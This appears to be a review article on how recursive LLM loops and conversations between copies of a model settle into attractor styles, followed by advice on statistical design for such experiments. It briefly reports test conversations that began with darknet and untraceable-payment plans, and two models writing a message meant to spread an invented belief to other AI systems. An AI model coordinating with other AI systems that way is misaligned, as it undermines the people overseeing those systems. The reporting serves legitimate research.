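A loop that uses the same model, prompt and settings for every rewrite can lose information about the original text but never regain it. Geng and colleagues show this with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If two originals lead to two distributions of possible texts, another rewrite can reduce the divergence between them or leave it unchanged, but cannot increase it. The texts may still look less alike after a rewrite, because two similar sentences can lead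 to very different paraphrases.

### Instructions that make loops converge or wander

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran two loops of 50 steps each with a small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Both started from the same sentence, which said that music can connect people across cultures and generations. In the first loop, the model was told to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning. In the second, it was told to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Tacheny measured how similar the sentences were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

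In the first loop, consecutive sentences had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75, so the loop had settled near its starting text. In the second loop, similarity between consecutive sentences fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Tacheny found no stable group of sentences there.

Tacheny saw no alternation in the paraphrasing loop, but the measure would probably have missed alternation between near-synonyms such as "safeguard" and "protection", because the meaning would barely change.

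Tacheny concludes that the instruction, rather than the model, determines whether a loop converges. The experiment used only one model and one starting sentence, so it cannot show that the choice of model doesn't matter. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran both kinds of loop with GPT-4o-mini and classified them differently from Tacheny. The paraphrasing loop oscillated, and the loop that summarised and negated collapsed into texts with little variety.

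Gurkan and colleagues tested instructions on a larger scale. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small 2026 model from Google, change a short computer program 300 times, and they accepted every valid change. They compared 50 wordings of the instruction, then ran four of them 30 times each from the same starting program. The table shows the averages for these four wordings. Two programs count as having the same structure if they differ only in details, such as turning left instead of right.

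| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

A conventional program that makes random changes produced about 270 distinct programs and 143 structures, so the small programming language did not force the loops to repeat. The 30 runs of each instruction gave similar counts, so the wording mattered much more than the seed. The effect of the wording was hard to predict, and instructions that seemed to mean the same thing could give very different results.

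Models also differed under the same instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. Each combination of model and instruction had only one run, so these figures are less certain.

Gurkan and colleagues describe the repetitive loops as converging on attractors. However, a count of 301 programs after 300 changes must include the starting program, so a loop with only one structure kept the structure of its starting program throughout. Counting distinct programs within a loop also cannot show whether loops from different starting programs would reach the same attractor.

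Perez and colleagues' results fit the idea that an instruction can keep a text close to its original. Attraction was weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. A higher temperature strengthened attraction in the two more restrictive tasks but not in the continuation task. More freedom seems to let a model's own tendencies replace the properties of the text it received.

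How much text the loop keeps also affects where a run ends. In one of Kaplanski's set-ups, the model continued a growing text instead of replacing it. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of texts about 35 per cent of the time. Kaplanski then inserted 400 tokens of text meant to push a run off course. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, the insertion moved the run out of its original group, and the run was still outside it at the end, in about 36 per cent of cases. When the loop kept everything, the figure was about 50 per cent. With the 12,000-character limit, the loop had usually dropped the insertion before the run ended.

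### What happens to wording, length, tone and meaning

The wording usually still depends on the original sentence, but repeated rewriting can erase the effect of small differences in that sentence. When Wang and colleagues replaced a few words with synonyms, the rewriting loops mostly returned to their earlier cycle.

How the length of a text changes depends on both the model and the instruction. In Perez and colleagues' chains, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. Texts were pulled less strongly toward a common length than toward a common level of toxicity, so more of the original difference in length remained.

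In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) made 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, with instructions to pass on the important parts of the message each call received. This instruction encourages shortening, and a 195-word news article about library renovations shrank to about 50 words.

The subject of the original text survived repeated rewriting, but most of the details did not. Of the 26 items the researchers tracked, an average of 8.8 remained at the end. Most of the loss came within the first 20 steps, after which the number was nearly stable. The name of the city survived in every run, while quotations and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within a few steps. The final texts therefore still depended on the original, but only on part of it.

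Tone converges most clearly, starting with the first rewrite. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that personal narratives varied widely in style, while models' rewrites of them clustered tightly. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models' revisions moved the meaning of essays in a common direction, whereas people's revisions were smaller and more varied. But a common shift doesn't by itself make texts more alike. If every essay became more formal by the same amount, the essays would differ as much as before.

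In Perez and colleagues' chains, toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero regardless of the original text. Positivity stayed closer to its original pattern when models only rephrased the text than when they had more freedom.

Expressed confidence also converged almost completely. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and ran each through 100 chains. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, the five most confident versions initially scored 3.06 points higher on average than the other five. After 100 steps, the gap was 0.25 points, and all ten versions scored close to 4.4. The remaining gap was statistically significant, but it could be permanent or still shrinking.

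Emotional intensity behaved differently. The researchers wrote five versions of a post about a new job and scored their intensity from 1 to 7.

| Version | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

Every version became calmer, but the final scores still depended on the original. Their order changed, with the high-intensity post ending up calmer than the low-intensity one. The telephone-game test fails on these figures because a straight line through the five pairs, with a slope of 0.46, gives a limit of 0.54, which is below the lowest possible score.

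Chains that start from the same text can also end in different styles. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran a balanced account of data privacy through 100 chains. Another model rated each result on a scale from 1 (presents people's viewpoints) to 5 (organises the issue into an analytical framework). The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29, which they describe as a shift towards frameworks.

But the final ratings had a standard deviation of 1.88. If they were whole numbers, at least 85 per cent of them must have been either 1 or 5, so few texts were rated near the average. Some of the low-rated texts may have lost most of their content and no longer presented viewpoints. Either way, every chain had the same original and the same instruction, so the different outcomes must have come from differences that arose during the rewriting.

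## Conversations between copies of the same model

In self-talk, two copies of one model converse through a program that passes each copy's reply to the other as if a user had written it. Each copy normally receives the whole conversation, whereas a rewriting loop keeps only the latest text. In most experiments, the conversation drifts into a style that depends more on the model than on the opening message, even though that message stays in the prefix to the end.

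### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known case involves Claude Opus 4 and appears in its May 2025 system card, Anthropic's report on the model's pre-release tests. Anthropic connected two copies, gave them an opening such as "You have complete freedom", and let them talk for 30 turns. In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and their language became spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

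Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, write that more than 90 per cent of the conversations went through the whole progression, including the spiritual ending. But Anthropic gave that figure only for the talk about consciousness, and wrote "most" for the spiritual ending.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 of these conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one. Although the conversations shared a subject, their use of emoji varied far more. The most common emoji, a shooting star, appeared in 65.5 per cent of conversations, and a spiral in only 16.5 per cent. The spiral averaged 15 uses per conversation, or about 3,000 in total, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation.

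The free conversations are weak evidence for an attractor because they all opened with an invitation to do anything, and an attractor has to draw in runs from different starting points. Anthropic's automated safety tests are stronger evidence. An auditor gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13 per cent of the conversations reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. One began with plans for darknet nodes and untraceable payments and ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open." The pull was limited, though, since most conversations had not reached the state by turn 50. If the auditor was a Claude model, as in another test in the same system card, these conversations were also closer to a model talking to itself than they appear.

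### How a slight tendency could grow

A popular explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies the other's tendencies. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander compares these conversations to an image model that keeps redrawing its own picture. A bias too small to notice in one picture produces a caricature after many rounds, and a slight bias towards consciousness and bliss could grow in the same way.

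A simple formula makes the idea more precise. Suppose one can score how spiritual a message is, with 0 as neutral, and that each reply scores

next score = r × previous score + b,

where b is the model's own slight bias and r is how strongly it matches the tone of the message it answers. Take b = 0.05. If the other speaker is a person who always writes neutrally, the model's replies stay at 0.05 and nobody notices anything. If the other speaker is a copy and r is 0.95, the score climbs to 0.79 after 30 turns and levels off at 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, twenty times the original bias.

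The value of r also determines whether early differences shrink or grow. When r is 0.95, the gap between two conversations with different openings shrinks by 5 per cent a turn, so about a fifth of it remains after 30 turns. When r is 1.1, the gap grows by 10 per cent a turn and is 17 times as large after 30. At this higher value, a conversation that began with a score below −0.5 would move away from spirituality, and one that began above it would move towards it. If every opening lies above that threshold, all the conversations become spiritual under either value, so researchers cannot tell from a shared ending whether the model reduces early differences or magnifies them. To find out, they would have to start conversations in different tones and measure the gap between them at each turn.

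The explanation also leaves open which tendency grows. Alexander assumes that the model starts with a slight spiritual bias. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interviewer suggested to Anthropic researchers that the copies instead reflect an inclination to be nice and helpful back at each other. Amplified niceness could explain the long exchanges of thanks, but not why the copies discuss consciousness. That subject may come from the set-up, since two copies with no task have little in common except being AI systems, and the conversations in the system card open with remarks about meeting another AI.

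The spiritual ending may have occurred partly because the copies could not end the conversation. When Anthropic gave them the option to leave, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually left before the spiritual language, emoji and silence began. In the 30-turn version, a conversation that was finished at turn seven would have had to continue for another 23 turns. The blank messages and folded-hands emoji may have been replies to goodbyes the copies had already exchanged several times.

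### Endings that change from one Claude model to the next

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, compares several Claude models. Each model talked to a copy of itself in 200 conversations of 30 turns, and every conversation opened with a variation on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table gives the results for three of the models.

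| Model | Most common subject | Ending reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The spiritual ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main subject in 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, Opus 4.5 used 0.2, and Mythos Preview used 37. The set-up was the same for every model, so these differences must come from the models, and the spiritual pattern is not a general result of self-talk.

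The newer endings all resemble a conversation that is over but has to continue, which fits the more mundane explanation. In one conversation, copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together, agreed to stop, and then kept exchanging farewells and emoji. Anthropic also noticed that some conversations began with a small invented task, but that this structure faded within a few turns.

The percentages also show that a model's conversations do not all end the same way. If 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations end in one way, two chosen at random will end alike between 30 and 51 per cent of the time, depending on how the remaining 45 per cent are divided. The differences could come from the random draws or the phrasing of the opening, and Anthropic's percentages do not separate the two.

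The comparison does not extend to the latest models, because neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, nor the *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, published in September, has a section on self-talk. Behavior changed steeply between earlier generations, so the newest models may no longer behave like Mythos Preview.

### Engineers, mystics and long goodbyes

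Other companies' models have their own styles. Early in 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, ran 30-turn conversations between copies of the same model, and did this for many models. Each model was given the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and tested with five openings, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want" and "No constraints. What would you like to explore?"

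Copies of GPT-5.2 drifted into designing systems. In one conversation, they worked through numbered versions of a "Growth Contract", a plan for career projects, even though one had pointed out that it had no job. When neither could supply the missing details, one invented a career in engineering and continued. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast turned to mystical wordplay made of physics terms, capital letters and invented words. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 discussed how honest their own statements were, agreed that the conversation was over, and exchanged several empty messages. One then remarked that the silence had become a loop too, and they said goodbye again.

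These styles were roughly the same across the five openings, but the openings are close to paraphrases of one another, so this shows only that wording mattered little. The sample is also small, so a style found in all five runs could still be missing from up to 45 per cent of runs.

In a more demanding test, copies of GPT-5.2 were given a subject, climbing. They began with ordinary questions about styles and difficulty grades, then polished a sentence explaining the grades to a stranger, and ended up repeating it to each other word for word. After the opening set the topic, the model's habits determined how the conversation developed.

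The exact repetition probably comes from the model's tendency to continue patterns in its prefix. Each repetition adds another example of the pattern, making the next one more likely, much as in the urn where the leading colour gets more than its share. A greedy rewriting loop must eventually repeat, but a conversation doesn't have to while it fits in the context window, because the prefix grows with every turn and the model never gets the same input twice.

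The MATS researchers also tried to prevent the pattern by telling GPT-5.2 not to design frameworks or protocols, number versions or write code, and to talk as a person would. The conversation began with why busy days can feel alike. By turn 22, one copy was asking the other to pick two words from a menu so that it could select a ten-minute exercise. The last message was a set of rules for writing a paragraph. Although the instruction stayed in the prefix throughout, it only delayed the pattern.

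Combining the ban with the climbing topic worked better. In three runs, the copies stayed on climbing without getting stuck in a loop. Some of the style remained, though, as they still analysed climbing much as an engineer would analyse a failure, tracing how one slip of a foot or hip led to the next.

GPT-5.2's style in these conversations seems to reflect its chat training rather than a loss of that training. A chat model learns to offer help, ask for missing details and propose a next step. A person usually supplies the details, but when two copies talk, both offer to tailor a plan even though neither has a task to plan for.

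The MATS researchers tried asking one copy to play a user, using two different models. The role gave the conversation a plausible start, but each model still drifted towards its own style, which suggests that the missing user was not the whole problem. A Grok conversation began with a bored office worker who wanted help with a spreadsheet and ended in capital letters about fantasy football and video-game bosses. In the Claude conversation, the user kept finding new ways to say goodbye, such as closing the laptop.

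Conversations between different models could drift just as far. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast invented a colour, wrote vows to honour it, and wrote a message meant to spread it to other AI systems. Claude eventually wrote that the two models were probably repeating themselves and suggested ending the exchange. They finished by sending each other the same three symbols.

### One open model at different stages of training

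The experiments on OLMo, an open model, are the most useful for tracing where these styles come from, because its developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The MATS researchers ran five conversations with each checkpoint in a series.

In the first stage of chat training, the model learns to imitate example answers. After 1,000 steps of this stage, the copies repeated lists of what an assistant can do, followed by ever longer chains of postscripts. After 6,000 steps, all five conversations reached a point where the copies kept alternating between the same two messages, typically an offer of help and a thank-you.

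After the next stage, which teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers, the conversations were much more varied. They included a programming tutorial and a fantasy story whose plot kept advancing. During the last stage, reinforcement learning, conversations between early checkpoints covered physics, gene editing and deep-sea squid. By step 2,300, four of five conversations consisted of short meditative messages with leaf emoji, in which the copies assured each other that they were present and listening.

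This resembles the spiritual style of the older Claude models, though this model comes from a different developer. Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards answers that a program can check, so it seems unlikely to have rewarded meditation directly. It may have made short, calm replies more likely for other reasons, and conversations between copies of the model may then have made this tendency extreme. This is only a guess, since there were just five conversations per checkpoint.

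Unlike the commercial models, OLMo had no single style. The five conversations of one version all ended differently. Two were meditative but not alike, one was full of flattery, one was still discussing a real subject (why humanity has found no alien civilisations), and one had moved to cultural themes and other languages. This looks like path dependence, in which one model and one set-up lead to several lasting outcomes. However, the researchers called their openings "seed prompts" and numbered the runs by seed, so each run probably had a different opening as well as different random draws. If so, either could explain the differences. Some runs were also still changing at turn 30 and might have ended up alike later.

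Repeated text compresses well, so compressing the transcripts gives a rough check on whether repetition drops after the first training stage. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model, transcripts from the imitation stage shrank by factors of 17 to 54. The factor was 16 after preference training and between 15 and 17 during reinforcement learning, so the drop seems real.

The differences within the imitation stage are much less certain. Four sets of conversations from the step-1,000 checkpoint shrank by factors of 17, 24, 43 and 54, which covers the whole range for that stage. Unless the settings differed between those sets, repeating the experiment changed the result as much as thousands of training steps did.

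The variety in conversations after preference training is compatible with the finding that alignment training made OLMo's story endings much more alike, because the two experiments measured different things. The conversation experiment looked at whether a conversation kept producing new material, while the story experiment compared the style of several continuations of the same story. A model can keep producing new material in a style that hardly varies from run to run.

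The MATS researchers suggested that self-talk moves a model so far from its training conversations that it falls back on the behaviour of a base model, which tends to repeat itself. The early OLMo checkpoints fit this idea, since they had received little chat training and repeated themselves heavily. The commercial models fit it less well, because their elaborate farewells and offers to tailor a plan are habits of a chat assistant rather than a base model.

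### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping had the copies debate instead of conversing freely. They chose 20 controversial social and policy topics, prepared three arguments for each side, and ran 20-turn debates in which one speaker supported a statement and the other opposed it. Seven models debated one another and copies of themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in shorter debates with itself.

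The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for replies with similar meanings. They subtracted the average list for each topic and tracked the remainder from turn to turn. Debates by different models began in the same region and gradually separated, and by the last turn each model's replies had their own region. The same thing happened when both speakers were neutral discussants, so the assigned roles did not cause it.

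Subtracting the topic average makes styles easier to compare, but it also removes most of what the topic contributes. This is partly why the remaining differences follow the model more than the topic. Without this adjustment, two models' replies on abortion would presumably be more similar than one model's replies on abortion and on school uniforms.

The most relevant test of path dependence repeated selected debates with three random seeds. The runs ended in comparable regions, which suggests that chance early in a debate had little effect on its final style. But the comparison is coarse because it reduces the 384 numbers to the two combinations that vary most between replies. Two runs could end at nearly the same point on this plot and still make different arguments.

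When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the region where its partner ended up when debating a copy of itself, but some models moved more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew other models towards it, while GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, shifted easily towards its partners. Haiku's partners also picked up some of its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself.

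Anthropic's results support the idea that this habit is specific to Haiku. In Anthropic's free conversations, Haiku 4.5 was the only model that mostly discussed the conversation itself, which was the main subject in 50 per cent of its conversations. The habit thus appeared in two very different set-ups, one with an assigned topic and one without, which is better evidence of a model-specific style than any number of runs with similar openings.

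To measure influence, Ko and Geiping draw a line from the point where model A ends when debating itself to the point where model B does. They then calculate how far along this line A ends when it debates B. Suppose the two points are 10 units apart and that, in a joint debate, Haiku moves 1 unit towards its partner and the partner moves 6 towards Haiku. Their pulls are 0.1 and 0.6, and the gap between them has shrunk from 10 units to 3. (These figures are invented.)

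The pull can be positive even if the partner has no influence. Endpoints vary by chance, so if model A's debate with itself happens to end unusually far from B's endpoint, a second debate will probably end closer to it, whoever the partner is. If the squared distance between the two models' average endpoints is D², and each model's endpoints also have a run-to-run variance of D², the expected pull without any influence is roughly D²/(D² + D² + D²), or one third. A model whose endpoints vary more will also look easier to influence. A fair baseline would replace the debate with B with a second debate between copies of A and calculate the pull again. The spread of Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation does not depend on this calculation.

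### A score that always exceeds one

Ko and Geiping also score how well each model's region is separated from the nearest other model's. A model's score is the smallest mean squared distance between its final replies and those of any other model, divided by the spread of its own replies, which is their mean squared distance from their centre. Every model scores above one, which they interpret as evidence of separate regions.

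It could not have been otherwise. If W(A) and W(B) are the two spreads and D is the distance between the two centres, then

mean squared distance between the sets = D² + W(A) + W(B).

Dividing by W(A) gives

score = 1 + (D² + W(B)) / W(A).

The added fraction is never negative, so the score is at least 1. It exceeds 1 whenever the nearest model's replies vary, even if the two centres coincide. Two models with the same distribution of final replies would score 2.

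Subtracting one from the score gives an upper limit on D²/W(A), the squared distance to the nearest model's centre relative to the model's own spread. The true value must be lower, because W(B) accounts for part of the same total.

| Model | Score | Upper limit on D²/W(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 3.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.39 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.05 |
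| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Four of the eight models score below 2, which is lower than two identical models with equal spreads would score. Even Gemini's 4.08 does not prove that its replies are separate from its neighbour's, because Gemini would get the same score if both had the same centre and the neighbour's replies were about three times as spread out.

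Low scores do not prove that the regions overlap, either. The spread adds up variation in every direction, but only variation along the line between the two centres can make the models hard to tell apart. With 20 topics, a model's final replies can vary in at most 19 independent directions. Suppose D²/W(A) is 0.4. If the spread is divided evenly among 19 directions, one of them along that line, the centres are almost three standard deviations apart and the models are easy to distinguish. If all the spread lies along the line, the centres are only 0.6 standard deviations apart and the regions overlap heavily.

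The score is compatible with both cases, but the gradual separation over the debate and the repeats with new seeds provide some evidence for separate styles. A direct test would train a classifier on the final replies from 19 topics and check how often it correctly identified which model wrote the replies on the twentieth.

### Persona drift and the assistant axis

Before these experiments, researchers had noticed that models can lose their usual character in long conversations, a change they call persona drift. Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, Lu and colleagues (2026) identified an "assistant axis", a direction in the model's internal state along which it moves in extended conversations. The drift was greatest when the conversation turned to reflection on the model itself or when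 the user was emotionally vulnerable.

Such an axis reduces a long list of numbers to one. If h is the internal state at some point in the conversation and v is a list of the same length that defines the direction, the position on the axis is

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ.

A researcher can track this number from turn to turn. If it moves steadily away from its usual value, the model is drifting from its assistant character, and the number may show this before it is obvious in the text.

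When two copies are free to discuss anything, they often reflect on their own nature, which is one of the subjects linked to drift. The change of subject and the change of character could then reinforce each other. However, a model computes its internal state from the preceding text, so its position on the axis may partly result from how the conversation has already changed.

Drift away from the assistant character fits Claude Opus 4's spiritual messages and Grok's wordplay, but it cannot explain every style. GPT-5.2's endless frameworks and the early OLMo checkpoints' offers of help look like an exaggerated version of the assistant character. A single axis could perhaps describe both kinds of change as movement in opposite directions, but they could still be different processes.

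Because drift is linked to subject, the model alone does not determine where a conversation leads. *Mapping LLM attractor states* tested this by giving DeepSeek-V3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection, none of which it had written, and asking it at the end of each what it was "feeling". The answers formed distinct clusters, and the input conversation predicted which cluster an answer would fall into. The model answered only once per conversation, so it had no chance to drift back to a common style. Over 30 turns of self-talk, it might have drifted back, as GPT-5.2 did after being told to avoid frameworks.

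## How to run experiments when a single run can settle in different ways

If runs from the same prompt can end differently, a single run cannot show what a model usually does. An experiment has to measure how often each ending occurs and separate the effect of an early event from ordinary variation between runs.

### Replaying a run and replicating a result

Replaying a run means reproducing its text token for token, while replicating a result means generating new runs and finding the same outcomes in about the same proportions. A replay cannot show that a result is typical, because even an outcome that occurs once in a thousand runs can be replayed exactly.

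*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats a language model as a deterministic function of the prompt and a list of random numbers, one for each generated token. A replay needs the same prompt, the same random numbers and the same function, including its rounding, so it requires batch-invariant software as well as a seed. A replication deliberately uses new random numbers.

| What to record | To replay one run | To replicate a distribution |
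|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact parameters and number format | The same version |
| Full prompt | Every token, including hidden instructions and chat formatting | The same text, or the full set of wordings |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p and length limit | The same settings |
| Seed | The seed and the method of drawing tokens | The number of runs, each with a new seed |
| Software and hardware | Exact versions, type and number of GPUs, batch-invariant mode | Versions and GPU type, in case results shift |
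| Transcript | The original text, to check the match | Every run, including failures, and the rules for labelling them |

It is easy to lose track of the model version, because a provider can change the model behind a name. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, compared copies of a model that had conversed with copies that had not. In one of their DeepSeek comparisons, the two groups ran under different model names, and the researchers did not record the exact versions. Part of the difference they measured in that comparison may therefore come from using two different models.

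Hardware can shift a whole distribution too. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same small reasoning models on five computer clusters. Average scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 percentage points for one model and 6 for another. Some of this is sampling noise. With ten seeds per cluster and the spread between seeds they report elsewhere, chance alone would typically separate the best and worst of five averages by 4 or 5 points.

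### Why fifty turns are not fifty observations

Suppose a researcher generates ten runs of 50 turns each and labels every turn as formal or casual. That gives 500 labels, but if each run settles into a style early on, its later labels mostly repeat its earlier ones. With R runs of m turns and a correlation of ρ between any two turns of the same run, the labels say as much about the overall average as

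R × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent turns. At ρ = 0.5, this is 500/25.5, or about 20. Longer runs would hardly help, because the result can never exceed R/ρ, which is also 20 here. Doubling the number of runs would raise it to 39. Statisticians call the denominator the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026) credits it to Kish's work on survey sampling.

The formula assumes that the first turn is as closely correlated with the fiftieth as with the second, as it would be if each run settled into one style and kept it. If the correlation is instead 0.5 between neighbouring turns and halves with each further turn, the same 500 turns are equivalent to about 167 independent ones. That figure comes from n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, borrows from climate science. How much information a turn adds therefore depends on how long early differences last, which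 is often what the experiment is meant to find out. Reducing each run to one number and comparing those numbers is valid in both cases.

Schessl tested how much dependence between turns affects statistical results, using 202 conversations between people and chatbots with 11,639 pairs of messages and replies. Schessl looked for links between 66 measures of the text and labels for manipulative replies. When every turn was treated as independent, 81 links were statistically significant, but only 47 remained significant after a correction for dependence. Schessl also surveyed about 30 papers that report statistics on turns and found that 26 made no such correction.

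Schessl's suggestion that the other 42 per cent of the links may be spurious probably overstates the problem. In 50 conversations held back from the analysis, 9 of 30 links that had failed the stricter test replicated, when chance would produce one or two. Of 44 links that had passed it, 25 replicated. The formula is also too strict when one of the two correlated series, such as the label, changes quickly from turn to turn.

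Copies of a model that talk to each other share a history, as the turns of a single run do. Zheng and colleagues had eight copies discuss how to divide a budget for 30 rounds, then gave them a personality questionnaire unrelated to the topic. The correlation between copies in the same run ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, depending on the condition. At a correlation of 0.13, eight copies provide about as much information as four independent ones.

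Zheng and colleagues conclude that each group of copies counts as one replicate. The correlations alone would allow counting each group as four. A better reason for counting it as one is that the experiment assigned the conversation to whole groups, so only a comparison between groups can test its effect.

The number of runs limits how small a p-value a test can give. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, a two-sided test that counts these divisions gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) normally used three runs of 200 rounds for each model and condition. More rounds would give more detail about each run but would not lower the minimum p-value. A fourth run per condition would lower it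 to 2/70, or about 0.03.

### How many runs to generate

A style that occurs in 20 per cent of runs has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of not appearing in any of five runs. It takes 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Comparing how often a style occurs in two conditions takes many more. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true shares and p̄ their average. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the number of runs per condition is about

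[1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives 93 runs per condition for shares of 50 and 70 per cent, and nearly 390 for shares of 50 and 60 per cent. Most of the self-talk experiments had far fewer runs, so they could detect only very large differences.

### When the average matches no run

Suppose half of a model's replies to a prompt are about 200 words long and the other half about 1,800. The average is 1,000 words, and 100 runs would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 840 to 1,160. No reply is close to that length, and further runs would only narrow the interval around it. If a new instruction made every reply exactly 1,000 words, a comparison of averages would find no effect. The ratings of the rewritten privacy texts had the same problem, because most were at one end of the scale or the other.

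Averaging over time can mislead in the same way. If every run jumps from casual to formal within one turn, but the turn differs between runs, the average curve rises smoothly, as if each run had changed gradually.

Plotting the individual runs reveals both problems. If the runs form separate groups, the share of runs in each group describes the result better than the mean. The researcher should choose the rule for sorting runs before looking at the results, because it is easy to find groups in a small sample.

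### Crossing prompts with seeds

In a crossed design, every prompt runs with several seeds. Let B be the variance between wordings for one model, and W the variance between runs of the same wording. With V wordings and R runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

B/V + W/(V × R).

The second term depends only on the total number of runs, so for a fixed total it is better to spread the runs over more wordings. But with one run per wording, a difference between two wordings could equally be a difference between two runs, as Haase and colleagues point out. Separating B from W takes at least two runs of each wording.

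In their data on the originality of ideas, B was about 4.6 times W for a given model. At that ratio, 100 runs of one wording would give a standard error about three times as large as ten runs of each of ten wordings. Spreading runs over paraphrases would help less, since paraphrasing barely changed originality. If the question is about one fixed prompt, such as the instructions of a product already in use, B doesn't matter and all the runs should use that prompt.

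Experiments that compare two kinds of message need several paraphrases of each. If researchers use one sentence of praise and one of criticism to test whether early praise changes a model's tone, even a thousand runs can show only that those two sentences have different effects. Ten versions of each would support a claim about praise in general, provided the analysis counts each version, not each run, as one replicate. Paraphrasing does not rule out the effect of a feature shared by all versions of one kind. For example, if every sentence of praise is shorter than every sentence of criticism, length could still explain the result.

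Researchers can also cross events within a run. Zheng and colleagues varied whether the copies received private instructions and whether they conversed. Among copies with the same kinds of instructions, conversation increased the change in questionnaire answers by about 0.9 points, summed over five personality traits.

They then added a control in which each copy wrote about as much text alone. Writing alone increased the change by about 0.7 points, roughly three quarters of the effect of conversation, and the two effects were not statistically different. Their title attributes the change to social interaction, but most of it may come from generating a long text. The crossed design by itself could not have shown this, because the copies that did not converse wrote nothing in between.

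The model that labels the outcomes can also add variation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three models judged whether replies were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in the average rating, and disagreement between judges over particular replies accounted for another 17 per cent. The wording of the judging prompt by itself accounted for less than 0.5 per cent.

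Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between questions were the largest source of variation instead. Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot to find the largest source before spending the rest of the budget.

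### Restarting from a shared prefix

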